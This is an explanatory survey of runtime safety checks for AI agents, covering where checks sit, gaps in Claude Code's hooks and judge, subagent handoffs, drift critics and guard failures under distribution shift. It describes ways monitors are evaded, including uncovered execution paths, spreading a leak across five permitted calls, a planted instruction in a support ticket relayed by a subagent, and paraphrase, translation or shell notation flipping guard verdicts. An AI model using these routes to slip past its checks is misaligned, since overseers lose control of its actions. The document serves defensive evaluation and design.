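| Inside the harness (three versions) | 5 | Arguments and, in two versions, the tool's name and the session |
| Kernel | 13 in theory | File paths, network addresses and process history |

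The counts leave out paths that a placement covers only in some deployments.

A check inside the harness can receive a call to `read_file` with the argument `/data/r.txt`. The kernel records only that some process opened that file, without the tool, the session or the contents. A kernel check could therefore block every connection to a payment service, but it couldn't apply a $100 limit to refunds. The kernel's records also include processes unrelated to the agent.

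Five of the 15 paths bypass checks placed anywhere except the kernel. Adding a gateway to a harness check therefore gives the policy more information about some actions but covers none of those five paths. Gateways were the largest group when Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products by placement.

To test their predictions, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions through a harness called Pi, without a language model. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the results don't depend on a check's own log. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and a harness check combined with a gateway evaluated all seven and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, evaluated seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Between them the two would have evaluated 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers didn't run them together.

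ActPlane fell well short of the theoretical 13 paths because a kernel control covers only the operations it has hooks for. It also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions mentioned.

The replayed actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for the other 11 rest on analysis. "Checked" means that an action passed a point where a policy could have stopped it, and doesn't mean that the verdict was right. The number of paths also isn't the share of actions. An agent might send nearly all its actions through the five paths that a harness check covers, or it might do its most dangerous work elsewhere. (Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list of paths in discussion with two language models, and they don't prove that it is complete.)

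### Do harness checks cover Claude Code's file edits?

One entry in the study conflicts with Anthropic's documentation. Toyoda and colleagues classify direct operations, in which the harness process opens a file itself, as outside the reach of every harness check, and they give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples. But according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a `PreToolUse` hook with a matcher such as `Edit|Write` runs on these tools. Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation also lists hooks as the first step Claude Code goes through when the model requests a tool.

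Anthropic's account is more convincing on this point. Toyoda and colleagues classified Claude Code from its documentation without running it, and the file writes that escaped harness checks in their tests came from Pi. They also write that this path includes a tool call, which is enough to trigger `PreToolUse`.

The category makes more sense for things a tool does that its call doesn't describe. For example, a reporting tool might also save a temporary copy of the customer data it used. A hook can veto the call, but it gets no separate event for the copy. With Claude Code's editing tools, by contrast, the call describes the change to the file, so vetoing the call prevents the edit.

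Whether a hook covers edits depends on how the operator configures it. The `block-rm.sh` hook matches only `Bash`, so it never runs on an edit, while a hook for `Edit|Write` doesn't run when a shell command changes the same file. Claude Code also has a `FileChanged` hook, but it runs after a watched file has changed on disk, which is too late to block the change.

### Exemptions by design

Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic says it exempts edits inside the project from auto mode's judge because the user can review them through version control and because routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a verdict. The first reason is strong when version control has a recent copy of the file. It is weaker when an edit overwrites the user's unsaved work or changes a settings file that a running program reloads immediately.

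The exemption has limits. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, writes to protected paths go to the judge even if one of the user's allow rules matches. The judge may also review an edit later. By default, it blocks a commit or upload if running the changed code would send secrets out of the repository. An agent can therefore edit a deployment script without review, but the judge evaluates the change when the agent tries to commit it.

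An action that skips the judge can still face another check. By default, Claude Code responds to certain commands that would delete critical folders, such as `rm -rf /`, with a prompt or a denial instead of sending them to the judge.

In Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The judge reviews the program once, before it runs, and doesn't review the individual calls. It has to predict what the program will do, which is hard if the calls' arguments depend on data that the program hasn't read yet. The user's deny rules can still block individual calls.

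Auto-review exempts far more actions, and only 7.2% reached the reviewer in OpenAI's sample. OpenAI designed the reviewer to replace the person who approves or denies requests to leave the sandbox, and that person would not have reviewed routine actions inside the sandbox either.

Auto mode's exemption assumes that the user can reverse an edit, while Auto-review's assumes that the sandbox confines the damage. If an agent ruins the only copy of a file in its own workspace, the damage is confined but may still be permanent.

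### Handing work to a subagent

An agent can also act through a subagent. According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a harness check covers a subagent only if the subagent shares the harness's way of running tools or inherits its checks. In Claude Code, hooks defined in settings files run inside subagents and receive an identifier for the subagent, so an operator can give one type of subagent stricter rules.

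Auto mode's judge checks the delegated task when a subagent starts and the subagent's history when it finishes. Anthropic says Claude Code suspends the user's allow rules for launching agents, because such a rule could let a launch skip the first check. While the subagent works, each action goes through the same rules, exemptions and judge as in the main session, and Claude Code ignores any permission mode in the subagent's own configuration. The final check also covers the subagent's report, before the main agent reads it.

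A subagent's report needs review because it can carry planted text back to the main agent. Suppose a user asks for a summary of 30 support tickets, and the main agent delegates the job to a subagent. One ticket contains a planted instruction to install a certain program. The check on the delegation should pass it, because the user asked for this work. The check on the subagent's actions may find nothing wrong either, because reading a ticket changes nothing. But the subagent could repeat the planted instruction in its report to the main agent, which never opened the ticket.

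If the final review flags the report, Claude Code only adds a warning to it. That preserves the 29 good summaries, but protection then depends on the main agent heeding the warning. If the judge is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work, so this review fails open, unlike auto mode's check on individual actions. The judge still reviews any later attempt by the main agent to install the program. Anthropic's published error rates don't separate handoffs from other actions, so they don't show how often these checks catch a hijacked subagent.

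### Five permitted calls

Even if a check sees every call, it can miss harm spread over several calls if it considers each one by itself. *Five safe actions can create a forbidden world* outlines an example in which an agent reads, summarises, archives, links and emails a document. Suppose an employee writes, "Send Dana the delivery schedule." Dana works for a customer. The agent decides that she would also like some background and makes five calls.

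| Step | Call | Rule that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the project notes, which include the company's profit margins | The agent may read project files |
| 2 | Write a summary of the notes | The agent may create files |
| 3 | Put the summary and the schedule in an archive | The agent may create archives |
| 4 | Create a link to the archive | The agent may share files it created |
| 5 | Email the link to Dana | The agent may email customers if the message contains no confidential text |

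The email contains a greeting and a link, so it passes. Every call complied with the policy, but Dana can now read the company's profit margins. The first call was harmful only because of the last, which would have been harmless if the archive had held only the schedule.

A rule that depends on earlier calls can stop this. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences, and a call may run only if the history plus that call is a valid beginning of one of them. Write `c` for reading a confidential file, `e` for an email to an outsider and `o` for anything else. In ordinary regular-expression notation, a simple policy for the example is:

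`(o|e)* (c (o|c)*)?`

The agent may send outside emails only until it reads a confidential file. Its first four calls, `c o o o` (a confidential read followed by three other calls), follow this rule. Adding an outside email, `e`, would break it, so the harness denies the email.

The policy would also deny an email with only the schedule if the agent had already read the notes. Sapien can compare a value from one step with a value in a later step, so an operator could try to forbid only links to files based on the notes. But the model can repeat what it has read in any text it writes, and a rule that tracks files wouldn't catch that.

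Rules that keep state also depend on coverage. If the agent reads the notes through a path the check doesn't cover, the history contains no `c` and the email goes out. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite for such rules. It also reports that attacks in the STAC benchmark, which spread a violation over a chain of harmless-looking calls, succeed more than 90% of the time.

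Auto mode's judge can have a similar blind spot. Claude Code leaves file reads and searches out of the session record it sends to the judge, so step 1 would be missing. The judge might still recognise the margins in the summary's text, because the record includes the call that writes the summary.

A check that keeps state can also limit totals across calls, which a check on single calls can't. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a limit of 100 calls a minute across a group of agents in Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. If three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute, the total of 105 triggers the limit even though no agent exceeds 100 alone. A similar limit on total refunds would catch the long series of small refunds that the $100 limit permits.

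*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies rules about sequences of actions while the model is writing a call, so that it produces a permitted call. This avoids a denial and a retry, but the operator must be able to control how the model generates text.

### Microsoft's proposed critic

Someone has to foresee the danger before writing a rule about confidential files and outside emails. Microsoft's *ADR 0006* (2026), a design proposal for the same toolkit, describes a "constitutional layer" intended to remove that requirement. The layer is meant to address sequences of permitted actions that drift away from the goal, and harmful actions in situations that no rule anticipated.

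Microsoft proposes adding a critic, a separate language-model agent that runs after the ordinary policy check. It receives the original goal and the full conversation, then checks whether the agent's course of action still serves that goal. It can allow or deny an action, or pause the agent. Microsoft would run it when the agent starts a new phase of work, proposes a call with side effects or delegates a task, because running it on every turn would be slow and noisy.

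Three fixed rules apply regardless of the operator's policy:

- Irreversible actions need explicit approval.
- The agent must not do anything that could compromise the system itself.
- The agent pauses if its actions as a whole have drifted from the original intent.

In the example, the critic would run before the email was sent, if not earlier. Its record would contain a request for a delivery schedule and a history that includes the project notes. The critic could pause the agent even though nobody had written a rule about profit margins.

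The critic can only veto, so an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to run tools. The attacker could still make it approve everything, which would leave only the ordinary policy, or make it stop every job. The full conversation probably includes tool results, in which case planted instructions can reach the critic too.

Microsoft's toolkit does not appear to have adopted this layer. The April 2026 proposal is marked "proposed", which a June copy of Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* defines as under review, while "accepted" means implemented. The proposal claims that the critic pattern ran in production for more than four weeks with six types of agent and caught drift that had passed every policy check. But it gives no numbers for catches, misses or mistaken pauses, so outsiders can't judge how well the critic worked, and it lists a test of the added delay as future work.

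Unlike rules that keep state, the critic can respond to a danger nobody listed, but its verdicts are less predictable. The sequence policy always denies the email to Dana, while the critic might allow it as background material that serves the request. The critic might also treat a user's change of mind as drift. Microsoft keeps the toolkit's core policy checks deterministic and makes the critic an optional extension, citing its cost and delay as one reason.

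The toolkit also has a deterministic test for drift. As Siddique describes it, the agent declares its planned actions, a person or a system approves them, and the software compares each later action with the list. If the approved plan for Dana contained only "read the schedule" and "send an email", reading the notes would count as drift at step 1. But if the agent declared all five calls and someone approved them without much thought, all five would pass. In one setting, the software lets an unplanned action go ahead and only raises an alert and lowers the agent's trust score.

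### Evidence from other drift monitors

Tests of similar monitors suggest that a language model can detect drift fairly well, at least on benchmarks. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the history of an unfinished run and checks whether the agent has kept to its role, still pursues the same goal, and has evidence for its assumptions. With the two larger models tested, its F1 score for drift was above 93% on all three benchmarks. Its "benign coverage" was at least 95.8%. If that means the share of harmless runs it accepts, it could still interrupt about four harmless runs in 100. The researchers also constructed the drift cases themselves, and drift in real work may be more gradual.

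The information a monitor receives strongly affects how well it detects malicious runs. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compared four monitors on completed runs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| User's request and full history | 84.3% |
| The same, plus the agent's system prompt and other configuration | 89.7% |
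| AlignmentCheck, an existing open-source monitor | 90.9% |
| User's request and full history, plus a profile of what the agent may do | 94.9% |

The profile lists the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits, and which tool outputs to trust. Microsoft's critic mainly receives the goal and the history, as in the first row, so it would probably benefit from a similar profile. However, these monitors scored finished runs, while a critic has to decide before the email goes out.

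*PolicyGuide* (2026) represents a company's policy as a graph of required steps. A language model reads the conversation and proposes which steps each request has completed, while ordinary code stores the result and rejects any step or tool that doesn't exist. The first unmet step becomes the agent's next instruction. For the email to Dana, one step could be to confirm which files may leave the company. The language model still decides whether the conversation contains that confirmation, so if it wrongly marks the step as complete, the code stores the mistake and later decisions may rely on it.

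## Inputs the checks were not designed for

Even if every action reaches a check, some actions will be unlike anything the check's developers had in mind. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases that developers built and tested a check on and the cases it meets in use. It is the basis of an argument against leaning too heavily on test scores:

1. Developers fix a check's rules, training examples or prompt before the check goes into use.
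2. Agents then meet cases unlike the ones the developers worked with.
3. An error rate measured on one kind of case need not hold on another.
4. Therefore, a good test score doesn't by itself justify relying on the check in unfamiliar cases.

The conclusion is modest, since the check may still do well on those cases. But a small share of unfamiliar cases can change the overall result a lot:

overall miss rate = (1 − u) × familiar miss rate + u × unfamiliar miss rate

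Suppose a check misses 5% of familiar dangerous actions and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of dangerous actions are unfamiliar, the overall miss rate is 10.5%, about twice the rate you would measure by testing only familiar ones.

### A new tool, a new language and a gap in the policy

The shop's support agent, which has a $100 limit on refunds, could run into situations its checks were not designed for. The shop might add a tool called `store_credit`, or a customer might write in Amharic. Another customer might ask which neighbour has her parcel, when the policy tells the agent to help customers find their parcels but not to disclose anyone else's details.

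| Check | New tool | Unfamiliar language | Conflicting principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | The limit names only `refund`, so a credit of $140 gets through, or default denial blocks every credit | A limit on `amount` still works, but a keyword rule on the request no longer matches | The order of precedence decides |
| Classifier | The score depends on which training examples the call happens to resemble | The score can change because of the language alone | The score depends on how people labelled similar-looking cases |
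| Judge model | The judge can infer that credit costs the shop money, if the tool's description makes that clear | The result depends on how well the model knows the language | The judge chooses a principle, and its choice may change with the wording |

A rule list in which denials always take precedence would block a reply that names the neighbour. That result is predictable, but nobody at the shop decided it was the right one. If the policy doesn't mention neighbours, the rule list applies its default, a classifier still returns a score, and a judge model's verdict is a guess at what the shop would want.

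Some rules are never added to the list that a runtime check enforces. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in Claude Code's project instruction files with the product's built-in controls. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. Built-in controls cover 16.6% of the rules by a classifier's estimate, and human labels suggest the true share is lower.

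*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a classifier gives text a higher "unsafe" score just because it is in a non-Latin script. A customer who writes in Amharic could then be refused an answer to an ordinary question about her parcel.

### Can a judge apply a principle to a new case?

A check written in advance can still cover cases its author didn't imagine if it states a general principle. "Don't give a customer more than $100 in value without approval" covers store credit, vouchers and any other form of value the shop introduces later. A judge model can apply this principle to a tool that didn't exist when someone wrote it.

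At Uber, Pal and colleagues found that a fine-tuned classifier got worse on agents that were not in its training data and when an agent's job changed. They chose a general language model that reads a description of each agent's job, partly because it performed better on new agents. *LPG* (2026) presents a guard that receives the policy as part of its input. The guard scored an F1 of 77.9 on PolicyGuardBench, a set of policy violations by web agents that was not in its training data. Guards tied to fixed categories did much worse when the policy changed.

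An operator can fix some gaps in a judge's knowledge by adding a sentence to its prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges on 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the new term raised the average F1 by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and irrelevant explanations did little harm.

Changing what counts as unsafe worked much less well. When the stated policy differed from the judges' default standard of safety, for instance by permitting a subject they normally flag, they mostly still applied the default. A rule such as "treat any mention of alcohol as unsafe" may therefore have less effect than its author expects.

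Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, seem to have found the opposite. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. But their two policies covered the same risks and differed only in how serious a violation had to be, while Alloula and colleagues changed what counted as a risk. Judges may be more willing to follow a policy on the amount of risk to accept than on what is risky in the first place. (The studies also used different judges, and one judged chat prompts while the other judged agents' actions.)

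A judge model can handle a new case that its policy doesn't mention, but its verdict depends on its training as well as on the policy. Handling such cases is an advantage over a rule list when the training and the policy agree, but otherwise the operator may be enforcing a policy that nobody at the company wrote.

### When the same policy in other words changes the verdict

Weng and colleagues also rewrote policies, and three people confirmed that each rewrite kept the original meaning. Some rewrites used different words or sentence structures, and others moved exceptions into a separate section at the start. The researchers tested four small judge models and subtracted the changes in decisions that occur when a judge gets the identical prompt again.

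The rewrites still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four judges. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases, where the human labels agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no extra changes from rewriting, though 31% of its remaining changes were on clear cases. Half of the cases taken from the main benchmark were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of cases.

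An error rate therefore applies only to the policy wording it was measured with. Auto mode lets administrators edit its exceptions in prose, and even if they only tidy the wording, nobody has measured the judge's error rate on the new text.

A guard model's verdict can also change when a reply is reworded without changing its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports that a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both sentences are refusals, but the second counts as unsafe because its score is below 0.5. Across six guard models, less than 1% of the replies that a guard confidently rated safe had a paraphrase it rated unsafe. Of the replies a guard confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase it rated safe.

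Changing only the spacing in a user's request can change a model's verdict. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports that such edits changed 1.7% of verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.7% of those from gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Much of that is probably random variation, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, but the operator still gets inconsistent verdicts.

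### How far narrow tools limit surprises

An operator can also reduce the number of unfamiliar cases by giving the agent few tools. If the support agent can only look up orders, issue refunds and send replies, no customer can get it to delete a server. A refund call might contain only an order number, an amount and a reason code, and a rule can cover every possible value of each. Such calls will rarely be unlike the tested ones.

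The agent's replies can still fall outside what the checks were designed for, because customers can ask about anything. So can the facts behind a tool call. The rule on `amount` works for any number, but its author may not have thought of an order that the customer paid for partly with a gift card. Narrowing the set of tools does not help with a coding agent, because its shell tool accepts whole programs.

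Monitoring real traffic doesn't reveal every input that a check wasn't designed for. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review's safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous ones. As with rules, someone had to imagine those cases. People who try to deceive a check also look for cases its developers missed, as OpenAI's testers did when they misled Auto-review.

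### Test scores on unseen datasets

Developers can test whether a check works on cases unlike its training data. Mou and colleagues did this for TS-Guard, their guard for tool calls. They compared the tool descriptions in its training and test sets on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The closest match scored 0.66 for the AgentDojo test set and 0.70 for AgentHarm. TS-Guard still caught 89% of unsafe steps on AgentDojo, so some of what it learned carries over to new tools.

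Classifiers are often tested on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, which is less demanding than testing them on an unfamiliar dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two kinds of test, using linear probes trained to detect malicious prompts in 18 datasets. For the harder test, Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained the probe on the rest, and scored it on the one held out. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 on the usual test to 0.912 on the harder one. Across four models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

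The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising that a prompt came from a collection of office emails, for example, was enough to label it. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained on datasets with both kinds of prompt.

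An AUROC of 0.912 is still far better than chance, but it is an average, and results varied widely between held-out datasets. When the held-out dataset was HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the standard probe classified only 43% of the prompts correctly. An operator whose users send similar requests would get little protection from the probe, despite its nearly perfect published score.

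*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even weaker results for judge models that decide whether an attack on a chat model has worked. The judges often performed near chance on distorted text from adversarial prompts and on replies from models they hadn't been validated on, and changing the threshold didn't fix this. The study tested judges used to score attacks in research, but an output check would have to handle the same kinds of text.

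### The same action in another language or notation

In the study that altered spacing, Demirkiran and Ernstberger also translated the user's request into five languages. They tested 19 guards on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo. They left the agent's history, the proposed call and the correct label unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the language of the request.

Translation hardly affected the most capable commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant shift in German, French or Turkish, and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed none in any of the five languages. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps, and only guards with fewer than 10 billion had significant losses of recall. Errors also clustered in particular requests. Translating one request about hotels in Paris into Turkish raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked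 from 12% to 92%.

Gemini's verdicts were stable across languages because they didn't depend on the user's request. They stayed the same when the researchers removed the request altogether, since the agent's history already contained enough information. The benchmark therefore can't show whether Gemini could correctly determine from an Amharic request whether the user authorised a deletion, which is the question auto mode's judge most often gets wrong in English.

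A companion study, *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), changed the notation of tool calls while keeping the language the same. Guards are usually trained on JSON calls, but coding agents often take the same actions through a shell. *ToolRosetta* converted each call into an equivalent shell command, so that a hotel booking became `reserve-hotel` followed by its options. Software then converted every command back to confirm that nothing was lost.

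When actions were written in a new notation, the share of harmless actions blocked on AgentDojo rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of the five specialised guards. TS-Guard had coped with new tools, but it blocked 29% of harmless steps in the new notation, up from 7.8%. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, the increase was 38 points. Results for StepGuard and the commercial models hardly changed. Five specialised guards are too few to show which feature of StepGuard's training kept its results stable.

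*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) changed the language and the policy together. The researchers started with questions from 155 experts, such as health workers, teachers and lawyers, in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke it. The researchers then translated these into ten African languages.

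| Guard (F1) | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Llama Guard 3 was already weak in English because it works from fixed categories, while gpt-oss-safeguard reads whatever policy it receives. PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, didn't get worse outside English but was never very accurate. Eleven of the 15 models did better with the policy in English than with a translated one, so a company with customers in Ghana should probably leave its policy in English. Machine translation may explain part of the drop in accuracy, although the researchers removed the worst translations.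 The conversations were also generated by language models and may be easier to classify than real ones.

Across these studies, large general models held up best when only the language of the request or the notation changed. Operators therefore have some reason to trust them in those cases, but can't infer from these results how the models will handle an unusual policy.

### Two outside tests of auto mode

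Apollo Research's attack test for Anthropic measures transfer to unseen attacks better than most tests do, because Apollo gave Anthropic one set of attacks to learn from and held back another for testing the improved judge. On the held-back set, the new judge caught about half of the attacks the old judge had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old judge had caught.

If the old judge missed a share m of the held-back attacks, the new one's miss rate is

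0.5 × m + 0.02 × (1 − m)

The change is an improvement if m is above about 4%. The old judge's miss rate over both sets together was 12%. If m was also 12%, the new judge missed about 8% of the held-back attacks, which would mean it had learned to recognise more than the examples it was given.

However, Apollo wrote both sets, so they are probably more like each other than like attacks written by someone else. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks or whether the stronger judge also blocks acceptable actions more often. Blocking more actions of every kind would also have reduced the misses.

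The prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs is very little help in judging what auto mode adds, because the attacks almost never succeeded without it. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not been given, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which is about two successes in 2,160 attempts for three models with 720 attempts each.

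The results for Codex are more informative on that question. Attacks succeeded in about 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and about 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, so Auto-review seems to have prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Repeated runs of one scenario also aren't independent cases. If a model recognises a planted instruction once, it will probably recognise it the next nine times. A standard correction for this is

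effective number of cases = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With no successes in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. If ρ is 0, the limit is 0.4%. If ρ is 1, the ten runs tell no more than one, the effective number is 72, and the limit is 4.2%. Even the higher figure applies only to attacks like those 72. (The attackers had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they were new to all the models in the test.)

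### Letting a check abstain

A check that can't judge a case reliably could pass it to a person or a stronger model. Uber tried this with a check that quickly compared each request with stored examples and forwarded any it couldn't classify with enough confidence. Accuracy improved, but Uber decided the combined system was too complicated to maintain.

Abstaining works only if the check gives uncertain scores when it is wrong. Suppose it abstains on every safety score between 0.25 and 0.75. In Pinneri and Louizos's test, half of the replies that Llama Guard 3 scored below 0.25 had a paraphrase that it rated safe. Some paraphrases will score in the middle band, but one that scores 0.8 will pass. Some methods for abstaining have a mathematical guarantee on the error rate, but these guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which may not be true of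 inputs the check was not designed for.

The harness may do better to rely on facts it can check than on the model's confidence. For example, it can keep a list of the tools and languages in the test set and send anything else to a person. The first `store_credit` call would then go for review, however certain the judge was. This method would miss unfamiliar situations that involve a familiar tool, and after a large update it could send people so many requests that approval fatigue returns.

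### Default denial and dry runs

Default denial blocks any tool that no one has permitted, so an agent can't use `store_credit` until someone permits it. After that, default denial doesn't protect against unexpected uses of the tool.

According to Help Net Security, Google recommends a dry run (a trial period without enforcement) for its judge. Uber uses a similar period to find legitimate requests missing from an agent's list.

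Dry runs are good at revealing mistaken vetoes, because staff can read every veto in the log. Finding misses takes much more work, since someone has to look through the calls the check would have allowed. A rare case may not occur at all. If a certain kind of dangerous call comes up once in 10,000 calls, a dry run of 5,000 has only a 39% chance of including one:

1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%

A dry run needs about 30,000 calls to have a 95% chance of including such an input. This assumes that traffic stays the same, but a dry run in July would miss the product returns that follow Christmas. The check also doesn't block anything during the dry run, so the operator needs another safeguard until it ends.

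### Policy updates and retraining

After an unfamiliar case turns up, the operator can add it to the policy, which may take minutes for a rule list or a judge, as with extending the $100 limit to store credit. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that automates this step. One model analyses an unfamiliar domain and writes code for a new check, the system audits the code, and another model combines it with related checks from a library. EVOLVE's F1 stayed between 0.86 and 0.92 in all test scenarios. This is a promising way to respond to a new domain, but code that a model writes for an unfamiliar risk can leave out the same things a person would, and the audit has to detect those omissions.

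Sometimes it is easier to change the input than the check. In the notation study, a parser of about forty lines turned the shell commands back into ordinary tool calls, which restored the guards' original verdicts. The conversion is exact because the researchers had generated the commands from such calls, but it wouldn't work for an arbitrary program that an agent writes. Requests could similarly be translated into English before a guard reads them, though Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test this.

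Retraining a classifier takes longer and mostly helps with cases like the new examples. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but barely helped on two others. Fomin tried several standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets, but none closed the gap.

Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores, without new human labels. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the average share of replies whose verdict changed with paraphrasing fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by about two points. Results were mixed for styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Among replies that Granite Guardian confidently rated safe, the share with a changed verdict rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

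An update can also make a check worse at something it used to do well. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models in eight domains and found that newer versions in a series covered more kinds of risk but weren't always better on the common ones. An operator should therefore rerun the old tests after every update and keep some new cases out of training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, tests separately on policy definitions that were absent from training. The shop could likewise leave its store-credit cases out of the training data and check whether a guard trained only on refunds still stops a $140 credit.
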